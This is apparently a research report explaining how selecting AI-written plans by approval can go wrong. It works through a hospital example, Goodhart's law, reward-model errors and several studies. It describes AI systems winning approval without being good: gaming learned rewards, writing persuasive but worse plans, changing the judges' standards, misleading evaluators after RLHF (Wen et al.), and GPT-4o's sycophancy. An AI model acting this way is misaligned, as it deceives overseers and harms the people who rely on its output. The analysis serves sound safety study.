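In the normal model, this kind of selection moves the whole bell curve upwards without narrowing it, so the covariance stays at 0.5 and value keeps rising however strong the selection. In the three-plan example, value peaks when η is about 29, with about 92 per cent of the weight on the nurse plan, less than 2 per cent on the clinic and nearly 7 per cent on early discharge. Before the peak, selection mostly moves weight from the clinic to the nurse plan. After it, the clinic has hardly any weight left to lose, and weight moves from the nurse plan to early discharge.

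Bakshi and Bose prove the result only for these exponential weights. A version of it also holds for best-of-n if no two plans tie. Best-of-n multiplies a plan's chance of being chosen by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the fraction of all drafts with lower approval. This is the same kind of weight with ln F in place of A, so the relevant correlation is between value and the logarithm of a plan's approval rank.

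Raising a simple cut-off improves the average exactly when the plans it discards are worse, on average, than the plans it keeps. The hospital could check this by trying out a few plans that barely made the list and a few from the top.

### How large the gap can get

Knowing where value turns down does not tell the managers how badly approval can mislead them on the way. Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on that. Let w be the factor by which selection increases a plan's share of the mix, so that w = 2 for a plan that turns up twice as often after selection as before. Let the error be approval minus value, both in the same units. Averaging over the original mix, the apparent gain from selection is the mean of (w − 1)A and the true gain is the mean of (w − 1)V. The difference between them is the mean of

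(w − 1) × error.

Since w − 1 averages zero, any error common to all plans drops out. Managers who overrate every draft by 20 minutes will choose the same draft as managers who overrate none. Only the spread of the error matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-squares, then gives

|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σ × d

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and d, the distance moved, is the root-mean-square of w − 1. When the managers narrow N drafts down to k, d = √(N/k − 1). Picking one draft from ten moves a distance of 3, and picking one from a hundred moves 9.9.

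For the forecasts in minutes, σ was 17.3, so the limit with a hundred drafts is 172 minutes. The expected gap is about 38 minutes, because normal errors are spread over all the plans and only a few fall on the likely winners. The three-plan example comes much closer to its limit, because the score is nearly right about almost all of the mix and badly wrong about the one plan that selection finds. If the managers read the score as an estimate of worth, its error has a standard deviation of only 0.10. But putting all the weight on a plan that made up 2 per cent of the mix moves a distance of 7, which allows a gap of 0.70, and the actual gap is 0.43.

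Subtracting σ × d from the apparent gain gives the gain that the managers can guarantee if they know only the spread of the error. For the best of a hundred forecasts this is 50 − 172, a large loss. Adding drafts makes the guarantee worse, because the distance d grows as √N while the winner's apparent lead, if the marks are normally distributed, grows only roughly as √(2 ln N). If the error's spread is as large as the spread of the marks themselves, Bakshi and Bose prove that no way of selecting can guarantee any gain. These are worst cases, and a hospital with good reason to think its errors are normally distributed can expect to do much better. In practice, σ is hard to estimate because it has to describe the errors on the plans being searched, and Bakshi and Bose found with simulated robots that accuracy on ordinary comparisons can be a poor guide to it.

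### When large errors are not rare enough

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones hardly ever happen. When errors are heavy-tailed, their probability falls much more slowly as their size increases. Forecasts of waiting times could easily have heavy-tailed errors. For example, mixing up minutes saved per patient and minutes saved per day in a draft might make the forecast reduction thirty times too large.

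Suppose the value of plans is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Approval is value plus an independent error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, smaller than that of value, and approval correlates with value at 0.76, which makes it a good measure by the usual standards. About one plan in 940 has an approval score above 10. But plans that score 10 are on average only 0.42 standard deviations better than the average plan, and plans that score 30 are only 0.13 better. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, plans at a score that only one in 940 exceeds would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average.

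A normally distributed value is almost never close to 10, while an error of that size occurs about once in a thousand drafts. So a draft marked 10 is nearly always an ordinary draft with a very large error. As selection strengthens, the value of the selected drafts first rises, then falls back towards the average. It does not fall below the average, because the error here is unrelated to value. Selected plans can be worse than random ones only when high marks go to bad plans, as happened with early discharge.

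Heavy-tailed errors remove the gains from selection only if large errors are more common than equally large differences in value. If a few plans are far better than the rest, they can score as high as plans whose marks are inflated by large errors. A capped scale, such as a manager's marks out of ten, also helps because it limits how far an error can raise a score. Forecasts in minutes and scores from typical reward models have no such cap.

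Developers who train on a reward model usually try to limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the original in KL divergence. Bakshi and Bose, citing *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), note that a KL-divergence guarantee is available when errors have thin tails but fails when the tails are heavy. For instance, a model in the example above could leave 99 per cent of its output unchanged and devote the remaining 1 per cent to drafts with errors above 10,000. Its average mark would rise by about 150 while its average value stayed the same. Its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.22, about the same as when the managers pick the better of two drafts. A limit strict enough to exclude this would leave hardly any room for useful selection.

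### Where the bad plans come from

The three-plan example assumes the bad plan exists. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses one reason to expect such plans in practice, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, resources are limited, and the measure people pursue leaves out some features they care about. Maximizing the measure then drives the omitted features down to their lowest possible level, because anything above that level could still be traded for a higher score.

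In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. For the hospital, x and y could be speed and thoroughness. Maximising x alone leads to about 4.25 of x and none of y. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the hospital starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts with 2 of each. Neth concludes that maximising an incomplete measure does not always end badly. He argues that it leaves true value lower than at the start if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Both conditions plausibly hold for a hospital that already takes reasonable care over discharges.

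The argument concerns what happens in the limit, and Neth says explicitly that it doesn't show how soon the trouble begins. It also involves no randomness, so it cannot replace the calculations for best-of-n, where selection can find an extreme plan only if the AI system has drafted it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure fails when it is optimized into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The optimizer's curse is regressional, because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. Their basic model assumes normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors work by the same mechanism but with a far worse result, so the label "regressional" doesn't by itself show that a failure is mild.

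The three-plan example is extremal, because selection has moved into a region where score and worth are related differently than they are among ordinary drafts. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The evaluators may have learned a rule that was only approximately right, with errors too small to notice in the usual range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. As an example of the second, shorter stays may be good for patients until the hospital starts discharging people who still need treatment.

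Their general definition of a Goodhart effect is that optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and measure to collapse. Taken strictly, this definition would include the harmless fall from 0.6 to 0.23 among the finalists.

The arithmetic above assumes a fixed mix of drafts, so it doesn't cover causal or adversarial effects. A causal effect arises when someone acts to raise the measure. Suppose the best drafts were clear because the AI system had worked from nurses' detailed notes, which improved both the writing and the plans. If the managers respond by asking for clearer writing, approval will rise but the plans won't improve. An adversarial effect arises when someone uses their knowledge of how the managers choose to pursue a goal of their own. For example, a firm that sells booking software for evening clinics could give the system background documents that make clinic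 plans read well. In both cases the mix of drafts changes, so the hospital would have to measure its correlations again.

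## How a plan can win approval without being good

Sensible managers can give a bad plan a high mark for several reasons. They may have overlooked something, or the draft may read better than the plan works. They may also approve a step because of what it is supposed to lead to, or the plan may change the people who judge it. An investigator needs to know which of these happened, because different mistakes leave traces in different records.

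### What nobody asked about

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Steiner uses him to illustrate what he calls an object-level error, in which people endorse a plan and are straightforwardly wrong about it. Midas did want more gold, but he hadn't thought about eating. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, says the genie could have asked Midas whether he meant to include food.

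Steiner gives three ways people make this kind of mistake. They fail to ask about an effect they would have recognised at once as important. They feel pressure to judge plans by measures that are easy to read or socially respectable. Or they become invested in a plan and find reasons to discount its problems. All three could help the early-discharge plan win approval. Nobody asks who will look after an eighty-year-old who lives alone. The managers mark the drafts on waiting times because the newspapers print them. The manager who first suggested looking at discharges explains away her colleagues' doubts.

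An oversight does little damage by itself. If nobody thinks about the canteen, most plans will leave it as it was. An oversight becomes dangerous when a plan can improve something the managers reward by worsening something they have overlooked. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how bad this can get in the model that Neth discusses, where a score covers only some of the attributes people value.

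In their example, the designers of a platform that recommends content care about four attributes. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, and true value is the sum of the four attributes. For the hospital, the attributes could be speed, savings, thoroughness and staff goodwill. Suppose the managers score plans only on speed and savings, and the hospital starts out thorough but slow.

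| Speed and savings (each) | Thoroughness and goodwill (each) | Managers' score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, the managers' neglect does no harm because the hospital really was too slow. By the third row, all the gains are gone, and gaining the last 0.14 points of score lowers value by almost 2 points. Value stops falling there only because thoroughness and goodwill cannot go below zero in this example.

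Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, maximising an incomplete score eventually takes the world below any given level of value, however bad, whichever attributes the score includes and whatever path the optimiser takes. Their theorem has two conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If the first condition fails, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete score. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses.

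A hospital plausibly meets the first condition, since no amount of speed makes up for careless medicine. Whether it meets the second depends on what the managers forgot, because canteen food can get only so bad, while a mistaken discharge can kill someone. Like Neth's argument, the theorem concerns the limit, which a committee choosing from twenty drafts will not reach.

Value is safe in the model if the optimiser leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of them. It can also be safe if people keep revising the score to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to keep up. A practical way to investigate a plan is to trace where its resources come from. If a plan cuts the wait by an hour by using more beds and staff time, an investigator can ask the people who used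 to have them.

### A draft that reads better than the plan works

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined people choosing among possible future worlds by inspecting them. They can use summary figures, follow-up questions and clever tests, but their inspection will always be much simpler than a whole world. He described a siren world, which a hostile designer has made irresistible to the inspectors while hiding something terrible in it. He also described a marketing world, which hides nothing evil but where everything serves to impress the inspectors.

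Armstrong then removed the designer from the scenario. If such worlds are possible, a wide enough search will find them, and because it ranks worlds by how well they pass inspection, it will put them at the top. Good worlds are unlikely to rank higher, since the people in them don't constantly say how happy they are. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If a summary score, an automated check and a human reader together decide the winner, the search will favour whatever passes all three.

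Hospital drafts can have the same fault on a smaller scale. A good discharge rule has exceptions for patients who live alone, for patients on blood thinners, and for nights when no district nurse is working. Each exception improves the plan but makes the draft more tedious to read. Among five hundred drafts, a few will accurately describe, in half a page, a plan with one simple rule and no exceptions. The managers will understand it at once and feel confident about it.

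Several readers objected to Armstrong's argument. They agreed that the most impressive world is probably not the best one, but saw no reason to think it worse than a random world that also passes inspection. They argued that choosing the most impressive acceptable world does no harm if impressiveness is unrelated to quality among those worlds, and is the best option if impressiveness is the best available estimate of quality. Armstrong granted the point, but replied that making a world as impressive as possible probably diverts effort from everything else, much as the world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples. Another reader suggested that the relationship between impressiveness and quality might turn negative near the top because real improvements become harder to find as plans get better, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy.

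The objectors' logic is right, and it agrees with Bakshi and Bose's result that value falls only where approval and value are negatively correlated among the plans that selection currently favours. Armstrong's conclusion therefore requires a trade-off between what impresses the inspectors and what they want but do not check. Some features of a draft involve no such trade-off. A handsome chart may lift a mediocre plan above a better one, but it does not make the plan itself worse for patients, whereas leaving out the exceptions does. The investigator should look for features that please the reader but make the plan worse, such as a single rule or a very short timetable. One way to find them is to have somebody rewrite the finalists in the same dry format, with every special case spelled out, and give the rewritten versions to managers who have not seen the originals.

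A longer list is more likely to contain a rare bad plan that wins, as early discharge does in the three-plan example. The managers can avoid this by taking the first acceptable draft instead of the best-rated one. Suppose one draft in 20 is good, one in 5,000 is a marketing plan that would outscore all the good ones, and the managers would reject the rest. Taking the best-rated of 20,000 independent drafts would give them a marketing plan 98 per cent of the time. Taking the first acceptable draft would give them one about 0.4 per cent of the time, however long the list is.

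### Approval for what a step promises

A week of training for the triage nurses takes staff off the floor and lengthens that week's waits. The managers approve it anyway, because a faster intake procedure will follow. Their approval is sensible, but it can mislead a system that learns from it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish a situation's reward, which is how good it is to be in now, from its value, which also includes the rewards expected later. They show that confusing the two even slightly can lead to the worst possible result.

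Their example has three states, which can stand for three kinds of week at the hospital. An ordinary week has a reward of 0, and a training week has a reward of −1. A launch week, when the new procedure starts, has a large reward, here 20, which stands for all the procedure's benefits. When the department tries to move on, an ordinary week leads to training only 1 time in 100, because reforms need money and a quiet season. Training then leads straight to a launch, and a launch leads back to ordinary weeks. The department can also stay where it is and follow one training week with another.

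If the department always moves on when it can, a full cycle takes 102 weeks on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a week. If it stays in training forever, it earns −1 a week, and no policy does worse.

Now suppose the managers give marks that match the true rewards, except that they give a training week +1 because they can see what it leads to. Moving on then earns 21 marks every 102 weeks, or 0.21 a week, while permanent training earns 1 a week. A system that maximises its average mark will therefore propose permanent training. Any mark for training above about 0.2 has the same effect.

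How much confusion does that take? Marklund and colleagues write the mark, up to a change of scale, as

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. With these numbers, the value of a training week is 18.6 higher than that of an ordinary week, almost as much as the 19.8 for a launch. A β of little more than 6 per cent is therefore enough to trap the system. They prove that however small a fixed β is, the system gets stuck once the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough.

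The trap occurs only if the system can rarely return to a highly rewarding state but can often return to an unrewarding, promising one. If an ordinary week led to training with a probability of 1 in 15, moving on would earn 1.24 marks a week, and giving training a mark of +1 would do no harm.

Ordinary human choices can introduce this confusion into reward models. A person comparing two short pieces of behaviour considers where each one ends, but the usual fitting method assumes that the person only adds up the rewards along the way. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant if people choose in this forward-looking way between single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the states, and the data is unlimited.

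They also cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient would stop coming and bring no more reward, so the system keeps repeating the one-minute exercise. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a coding system that gets good feedback when a company deploys its code, and so learns to write code that the company will deploy rather than code that does what people want.

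The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. The trap also requires repeated decisions, so a hospital that chooses one complete plan and carries it out cannot fall into it, though it may still overrate a plan that is mostly preparation. The risk is greater when a hospital lets an AI system propose the next step every week. In that case, the investigator should count how many preparatory steps the managers have approved and how many launches have followed.

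The managers could also mark each step by how it compares with the best step available at that moment. Knox and colleagues, whose work Marklund and colleagues discuss, note that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Another week of training would then get −1.19 if the department could have launched instead. But they also found that systems trained on approximations of such marks did poorly, so the managers would have to make the comparison carefully.

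### Plans that change the judges

Some plans consist of finding out more and then deciding. Steiner calls these indirect, and says they can be wrong at the meta level, meaning that the procedure for deciding is bad by the standards people apply to such procedures. Suppose the plan is to adjust the discharge rule every month in whichever direction has led to fewer complaints at the front desk. Managers might approve this because it sounds modest and responsive. But patients who have gone home do not complain there, so the rule drifts towards ever earlier discharge, and the managers end up with a rule they never approved.

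Steiner compares a system that modifies itself to water running downhill into the Atlantic. So many rivers reach the ocean that its water holds little information about where it came from. A hospital's procedure has a similar flaw if it would lead managers with very different priorities to the same rule, because the rule then holds little information about those priorities. The investigator can test for this on paper by starting the procedure from two opposed sets of priorities. Getting the same rule from both is not always a fault, since both sets of managers should drop a rule that turns out to kill patients. But then somebody should be able to point to the evidence that led them to agree.

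A plan can also change the managers. If it changes their standards while they are reading it, as happened to Steiner's auditor, selection for present approval favours it directly. A change that comes after the plan is in force cannot raise a mark the managers have already given, so selection favours such a change only when somebody uses later marks to choose plans or to train the system that writes them.

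In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this with the example of Bob. At each step, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which make him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob rates exposure at −100, the believer rates it at +100, and doing nothing counts as zero. If Bob rates each step as it happens, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so repeated exposure scores higher than doing nothing from the third step on. If only his final opinion counts, a single exposure is enough, because the believer approves of his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, and they argue that standard RLHF resembles it, since people judge a response after it could already have persuaded them.

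If the system serves Bob's first opinion instead, and he starts as a believer, it will keep him one and win him back if he begins to doubt. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant helps him become one, and he hates it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose opinion counts, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's case would fit a story in which the influence is welcome, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone which Bob is right.

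At the hospital, the early-discharge plan might come with a weekly report that prints the average wait in large figures. After a year of these reports, the managers judge the department by its average wait and see returning patients as the family doctors' responsibility. They sincerely rate the year's results nine out of ten, although they would have rated the same results four before the reports began.

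A high rating is weak evidence that a plan is good if the plan tends to win approval whether or not it is good. Later approval supports a plan only to the extent that it is more likely after a good plan than after a bad one. Suppose a plan has an even chance of being good, and managers normally end up approving 80 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. Their approval then raises the chance that the plan is good to 73 per cent. If the plan tends to win them over in any case, so that the figures are 90 and 85 per cent, their approval raises the chance only to 51 per cent.

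People also change their minds because they have learned something. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's judgements would have developed if the system had done nothing. The hospital could approximate this by showing the year's results, including the returns, to managers at a similar hospital that used neither the plan nor its weekly report. If those managers give a score of four and the hospital's own managers give nine, the plan has probably changed how the hospital's managers judge, though the gap does not show which group is right.

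### Which signals each route disturbs

| Why the managers approve | Signals it disturbs | Signals it mostly leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| They overlook something | Reflection by the same criteria; records that omit the same thing | The judgement of whoever bears the cost; later approval, if the managers hear about the harm |
| The draft reads well | Reflection; the judgement of outsiders who have only read the draft | Measured results; behaviour; felt experience; the judgement of staff who have worked under the plan |
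| A step looks promising | Reflection on each step; records that count preparation, such as hours of training | Waiting times; returns; discomfort ratings |
| The plan has changed them | Later approval; the behaviour and views of anyone else it has changed | Results that the hospital defined in advance; the judgement of people the plan has not reached |

Patients' discomfort ratings should also remain reliable when a plan changes the standards of the people who judge it, because most patients are not in the department long enough to absorb the new standards. The regional record of returns remains reliable in the last three rows, but in the first row it shows the harm only if the harm sends people back to a hospital. If a daughter gives up her job to look after a father who came home too early, no hospital will record it. The managers could learn of it by calling a few families, but they would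 have to ask an open question, since a list of known risks would leave out whatever they had already overlooked.

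## What studies have measured

Few experiments have measured how often people prefer the worse of two plans, because researchers need to measure both how much people liked a plan beforehand and what happened when somebody carried out that same plan. The second measurement took about three minutes in one study and up to three months in another.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the hospital's question. The researchers built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of AI-written plans. About half were arithmetic word problems, and the rest were trivia questions that took several look-ups, such as finding the country where the sport played by a certain team began. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans with different steps. The plans were not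 supposed to give away the answer, and the researchers checked their quality by hand.

Each user saw a question and two plans for answering it, then picked the plan they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed its steps one at a time next to a calculator or a search tool. It recorded whether the user's first answer was right and how many seconds they took, up to 180. Users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

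The random draw is essential. If people had received the plans they picked, researchers could not have told how they would have done with the plans they didn't pick. If the most capable users preferred short plans, short plans would also have looked more helpful than they were.

No user could try both plans for a question, because after the first they knew the answer. Each plan therefore had its own handful of users, about seven on average, and a plan could look better merely because abler people had drawn it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. For a user of ability θ and an item of difficulty β, the chance of a correct first answer is

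1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where γ describes how sharply the item separates able users from less able ones. With γ = 1, a user with θ = 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance when β is 0 and a 38 per cent chance when β is 1. The method also uses the time taken for correct answers, which it expects to be longer when β is high. Both plans in a pair serve the same question, so the one with the lower β counts as more helpful.

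The plan that most users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0 per cent of the maths questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions. With about 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus eight percentage points, so neither figure is clearly different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. The pooled figure, 53.8 per cent, is not clearly different from chance either.

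Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for their plans. These percentages alone do not support so strong a claim, because the measure of helpfulness is itself noisy. Suppose one plan gives users a 75 per cent chance of a correct answer and another gives them 65 per cent. If seven users tried each plan and we judged by correct answers alone, the better plan would come out ahead only about two times in three, so even users who always recognised the better plan would agree with the measure only that often. The measure is not entirely noise, however, because Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent carry out every plan, and for 62.7 per cent of the trivia questions, the plan that helped the agent more also helped people more, which is hard to put down to chance.

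Another analysis does not depend on the item-response score. It uses the random draw, which gave some people the plan they had picked and others the one they had rejected. The two groups had about the same accuracy and speed. The hospital would most like to know whether people do better with the plans they approve of, and in this setting they mostly did not. This also rules out a more favorable explanation of the first result, that people have different needs and each picks the plan that suits them.

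This is close to what this report calls decorrelation. Nobody had selected the plans for approval beforehand, but capable models had written them and researchers had checked them, so the pool was more like a shortlist than a set of first drafts. Approval may well have been better at telling these plans from muddled ones than at telling them from each other.

### What people liked about the plans

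To find what approval tracked, since it did not track help, Balepur and colleagues compared the plans on five surface features: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. Users preferred plans with fewer, shorter steps. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they preferred plans with less varied wording, perhaps because these looked more orderly.

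| | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in users' preferences that the features explain | 12% | 14% |
| Variation in AI judges' preferences that they explain | 37% | 58% |
| Variation in help to users that they explain | 0% | 5% |

After adjustment for the number of features, the figures suggest that appearance accounts for much of what automated judges like but only a small part of what people like. Surface polish is therefore a greater concern for a hospital that lets a reward model draw up the shortlist than for one whose managers read every draft. Liking short plans was sometimes justified, since plans with fewer and shorter steps helped people more in trivia.

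Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. For a trivia question about the notable works of the film-maker Andrew Stanton, one plan told users to look for his major films, and the other told them to look for his biggest box-office hit. People preferred the second plan, which may have sounded more engaging, but searching for those words led five users to an irrelevant page. Two thirds of those who used this plan answered correctly, compared with everyone who used the first. For a basketball problem, most people chose the plan with the more familiar method, but only 30 per cent of those who used it succeeded, compared with everyone who used the less familiar one.

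In these cases the fault appeared only when somebody used the plan. The researchers found the same in 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, where most failures came from valid steps that the person or the agent carried out badly. A hospital that checks its finalist plans for factual errors would miss such faults. A plan may correctly tell the front-desk nurse to order blood tests early and still fail because the order form is on a computer in another room.

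### What a reward model chose

Balepur and colleagues gave the same pairs of plans to six reward models that scored well on a standard benchmark. The models picked the plan that users preferred in 53 to 67 per cent of cases, and the plan that helped users more in 51 to 60 per cent. But they picked the plan that helped the AI agent more in only 35 to 43 per cent of cases, which is worse than choosing at random.

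In trivia, plan length is a likely reason for the mismatch between approval and usefulness. Automated judges favoured plans with more steps, but those plans helped the agent less. Whatever its cause, the mismatch matters to any hospital that uses one program to choose a plan and another to carry it out.

Choosing the better-rated of two plans is best-of-n selection with n = 2, the weakest form of selection. Because the agent tried both plans in every pair, the comparison shows that selection made a less helpful plan more likely. For human users, selection by their own preferences did no detectable harm and brought at most a small benefit. Neither result shows what would happen when choosing the best of two hundred plans.

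These results come from short tasks with one correct answer and from 2024 language models. Users' picks also had no effect on which plan the website assigned, so users lost nothing by choosing carelessly. The hospital's managers can study a draft for a week and ask people about it, but far more can go wrong with a discharge rule than with a trivia search, and most of it will happen out of their sight. Their approval could therefore be a better or worse guide than that of Planorama's users.

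### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied plans that take months to carry out. In an earlier study, the same team had asked experts to rate proposals for research on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated the AI system's proposals higher. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal. The AI system had written 24 of these proposals and people had written 19. Each researcher chose some topics and was randomly assigned a proposal on one of them, without being told who had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a four-page paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

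Mean scores out of ten changed as follows.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness is the score closest to the hospital's concerns. It is a forecast of how well a method will work when given before execution, and a judgement of how well it worked when given afterwards. It fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ones, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). The other three scores also fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones.

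The human ideas finished ahead of the AI ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Si and colleagues count each idea once, the final difference in effectiveness has a p-value of 0.27, and the p-values for the other scores are at least 0.18. The difference becomes significant on most scores only if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence. But four or five reviewers read the same paper, so their reviews are not independent, and the count by idea is more reliable. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

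High ratings beforehand also did little to identify which ideas would work. Among the 24 AI ideas, ratings before and after correlated at 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. With so few ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so approval might be useless here or fairly informative.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

Feasibility explains at most a small part of the fall. The researchers who carried out the ideas had to make some changes, but AI ideas needed only slightly more than human ones, 3.1 on average against 2.9. A change could still remove an impractical proposal's best feature. One AI idea had excited its first reviewers because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with an automated judge to save money and time, and a later reviewer complained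 that nobody had checked the results by hand. Researchers made the same change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out all six did not change the result.

The later reviewers also had more information. Reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work and ask how interesting it would be, while those reading a finished paper can see whether it worked, which comparisons are missing and how much computing it used. This would explain why overall scores fell for every group of ideas. It does not explain why the expected effectiveness of human ideas held up so well, since the same kinds of reviewers judged them in the same way.

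Selection is a third possible explanation, because the AI ideas were filtered much more heavily than the human ones. In the earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the AI system produced about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and about 5 per cent remained after near-duplicates were removed. A language model then ranked the remaining proposals by comparing them in pairs, and the team took its AI ideas from the top. In one version, a team member chose the final ideas by hand. The human experts contributed one idea each.

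The optimizer's curse can explain the later fall in the reviewers' scores only if the language model and the human reviewers shared an error, such as overrating ambitious experiments that nobody can afford. In the ordinary version of the curse, the scores used to select ideas are the same scores that later prove too high. Here the language model did the main selecting, but the scores that later fell came from the reviewers. If the model's errors and the reviewers' errors were unrelated, the reviewers would have had no special reason to overrate the ideas the model had picked.

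The gap could also arise without selection, because language models may write proposals that sound more promising than they are, including ones that never reach the top of a ranking. Testing this would require carrying out a random sample of the unranked AI ideas as well. If their scores fell just as far, the cause would be how the AI system writes, and if they fell much less, the cause would be the selection. Si and colleagues did not do this, so their study shows a large gap but does not establish its cause.

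At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work on 43 projects for such a test would cost about $115,000 before computing and reviews, whereas the whole Planorama user study cost $4,000. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a cheaper comparison. For each of 26 research ideas, a judge read the version the researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. Even with access to retrieved literature, the judge rated the untested version higher in ten of the pairs. This shows that a judge who reads only the final text cannot give a version credit for having passed a test. It does not prove that the ten rewrites were worse, since nobody ran them.

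### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after training them on scores that stood in for an evaluator's approval. People had a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about a long text, or short computer programs the models had written. People were more likely to accept the trained models' answers, but those answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

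This result is old and comes from small models, and the evaluators had limited time. The study's design is still better suited to identifying cause than those of most later studies. The difference between the two versions of a model was their training, and the tasks had known answers, so Wen and colleagues could distinguish better work from work that was only more convincing.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case outside the laboratory. In its account that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version,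 but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI therefore had two conflicting signals before the release, and it went with approval. The testers had only an impression, with no number to compare with the trial results. A hospital could easily make the same choice if nine out of ten managers liked a plan and one experienced nurse had a bad feeling about it. The episode is weak evidence about causes, though, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its account does not isolate how much of the flattery came from the users' ratings.

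### Ratings and harm

Thumbs ratings show whether users approve of something that has already happened, usually before they know its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with signs of harm in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. An example of the last is a user who asks the assistant what to write to a partner and sends the message word for word. A language model classified the conversations, and its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

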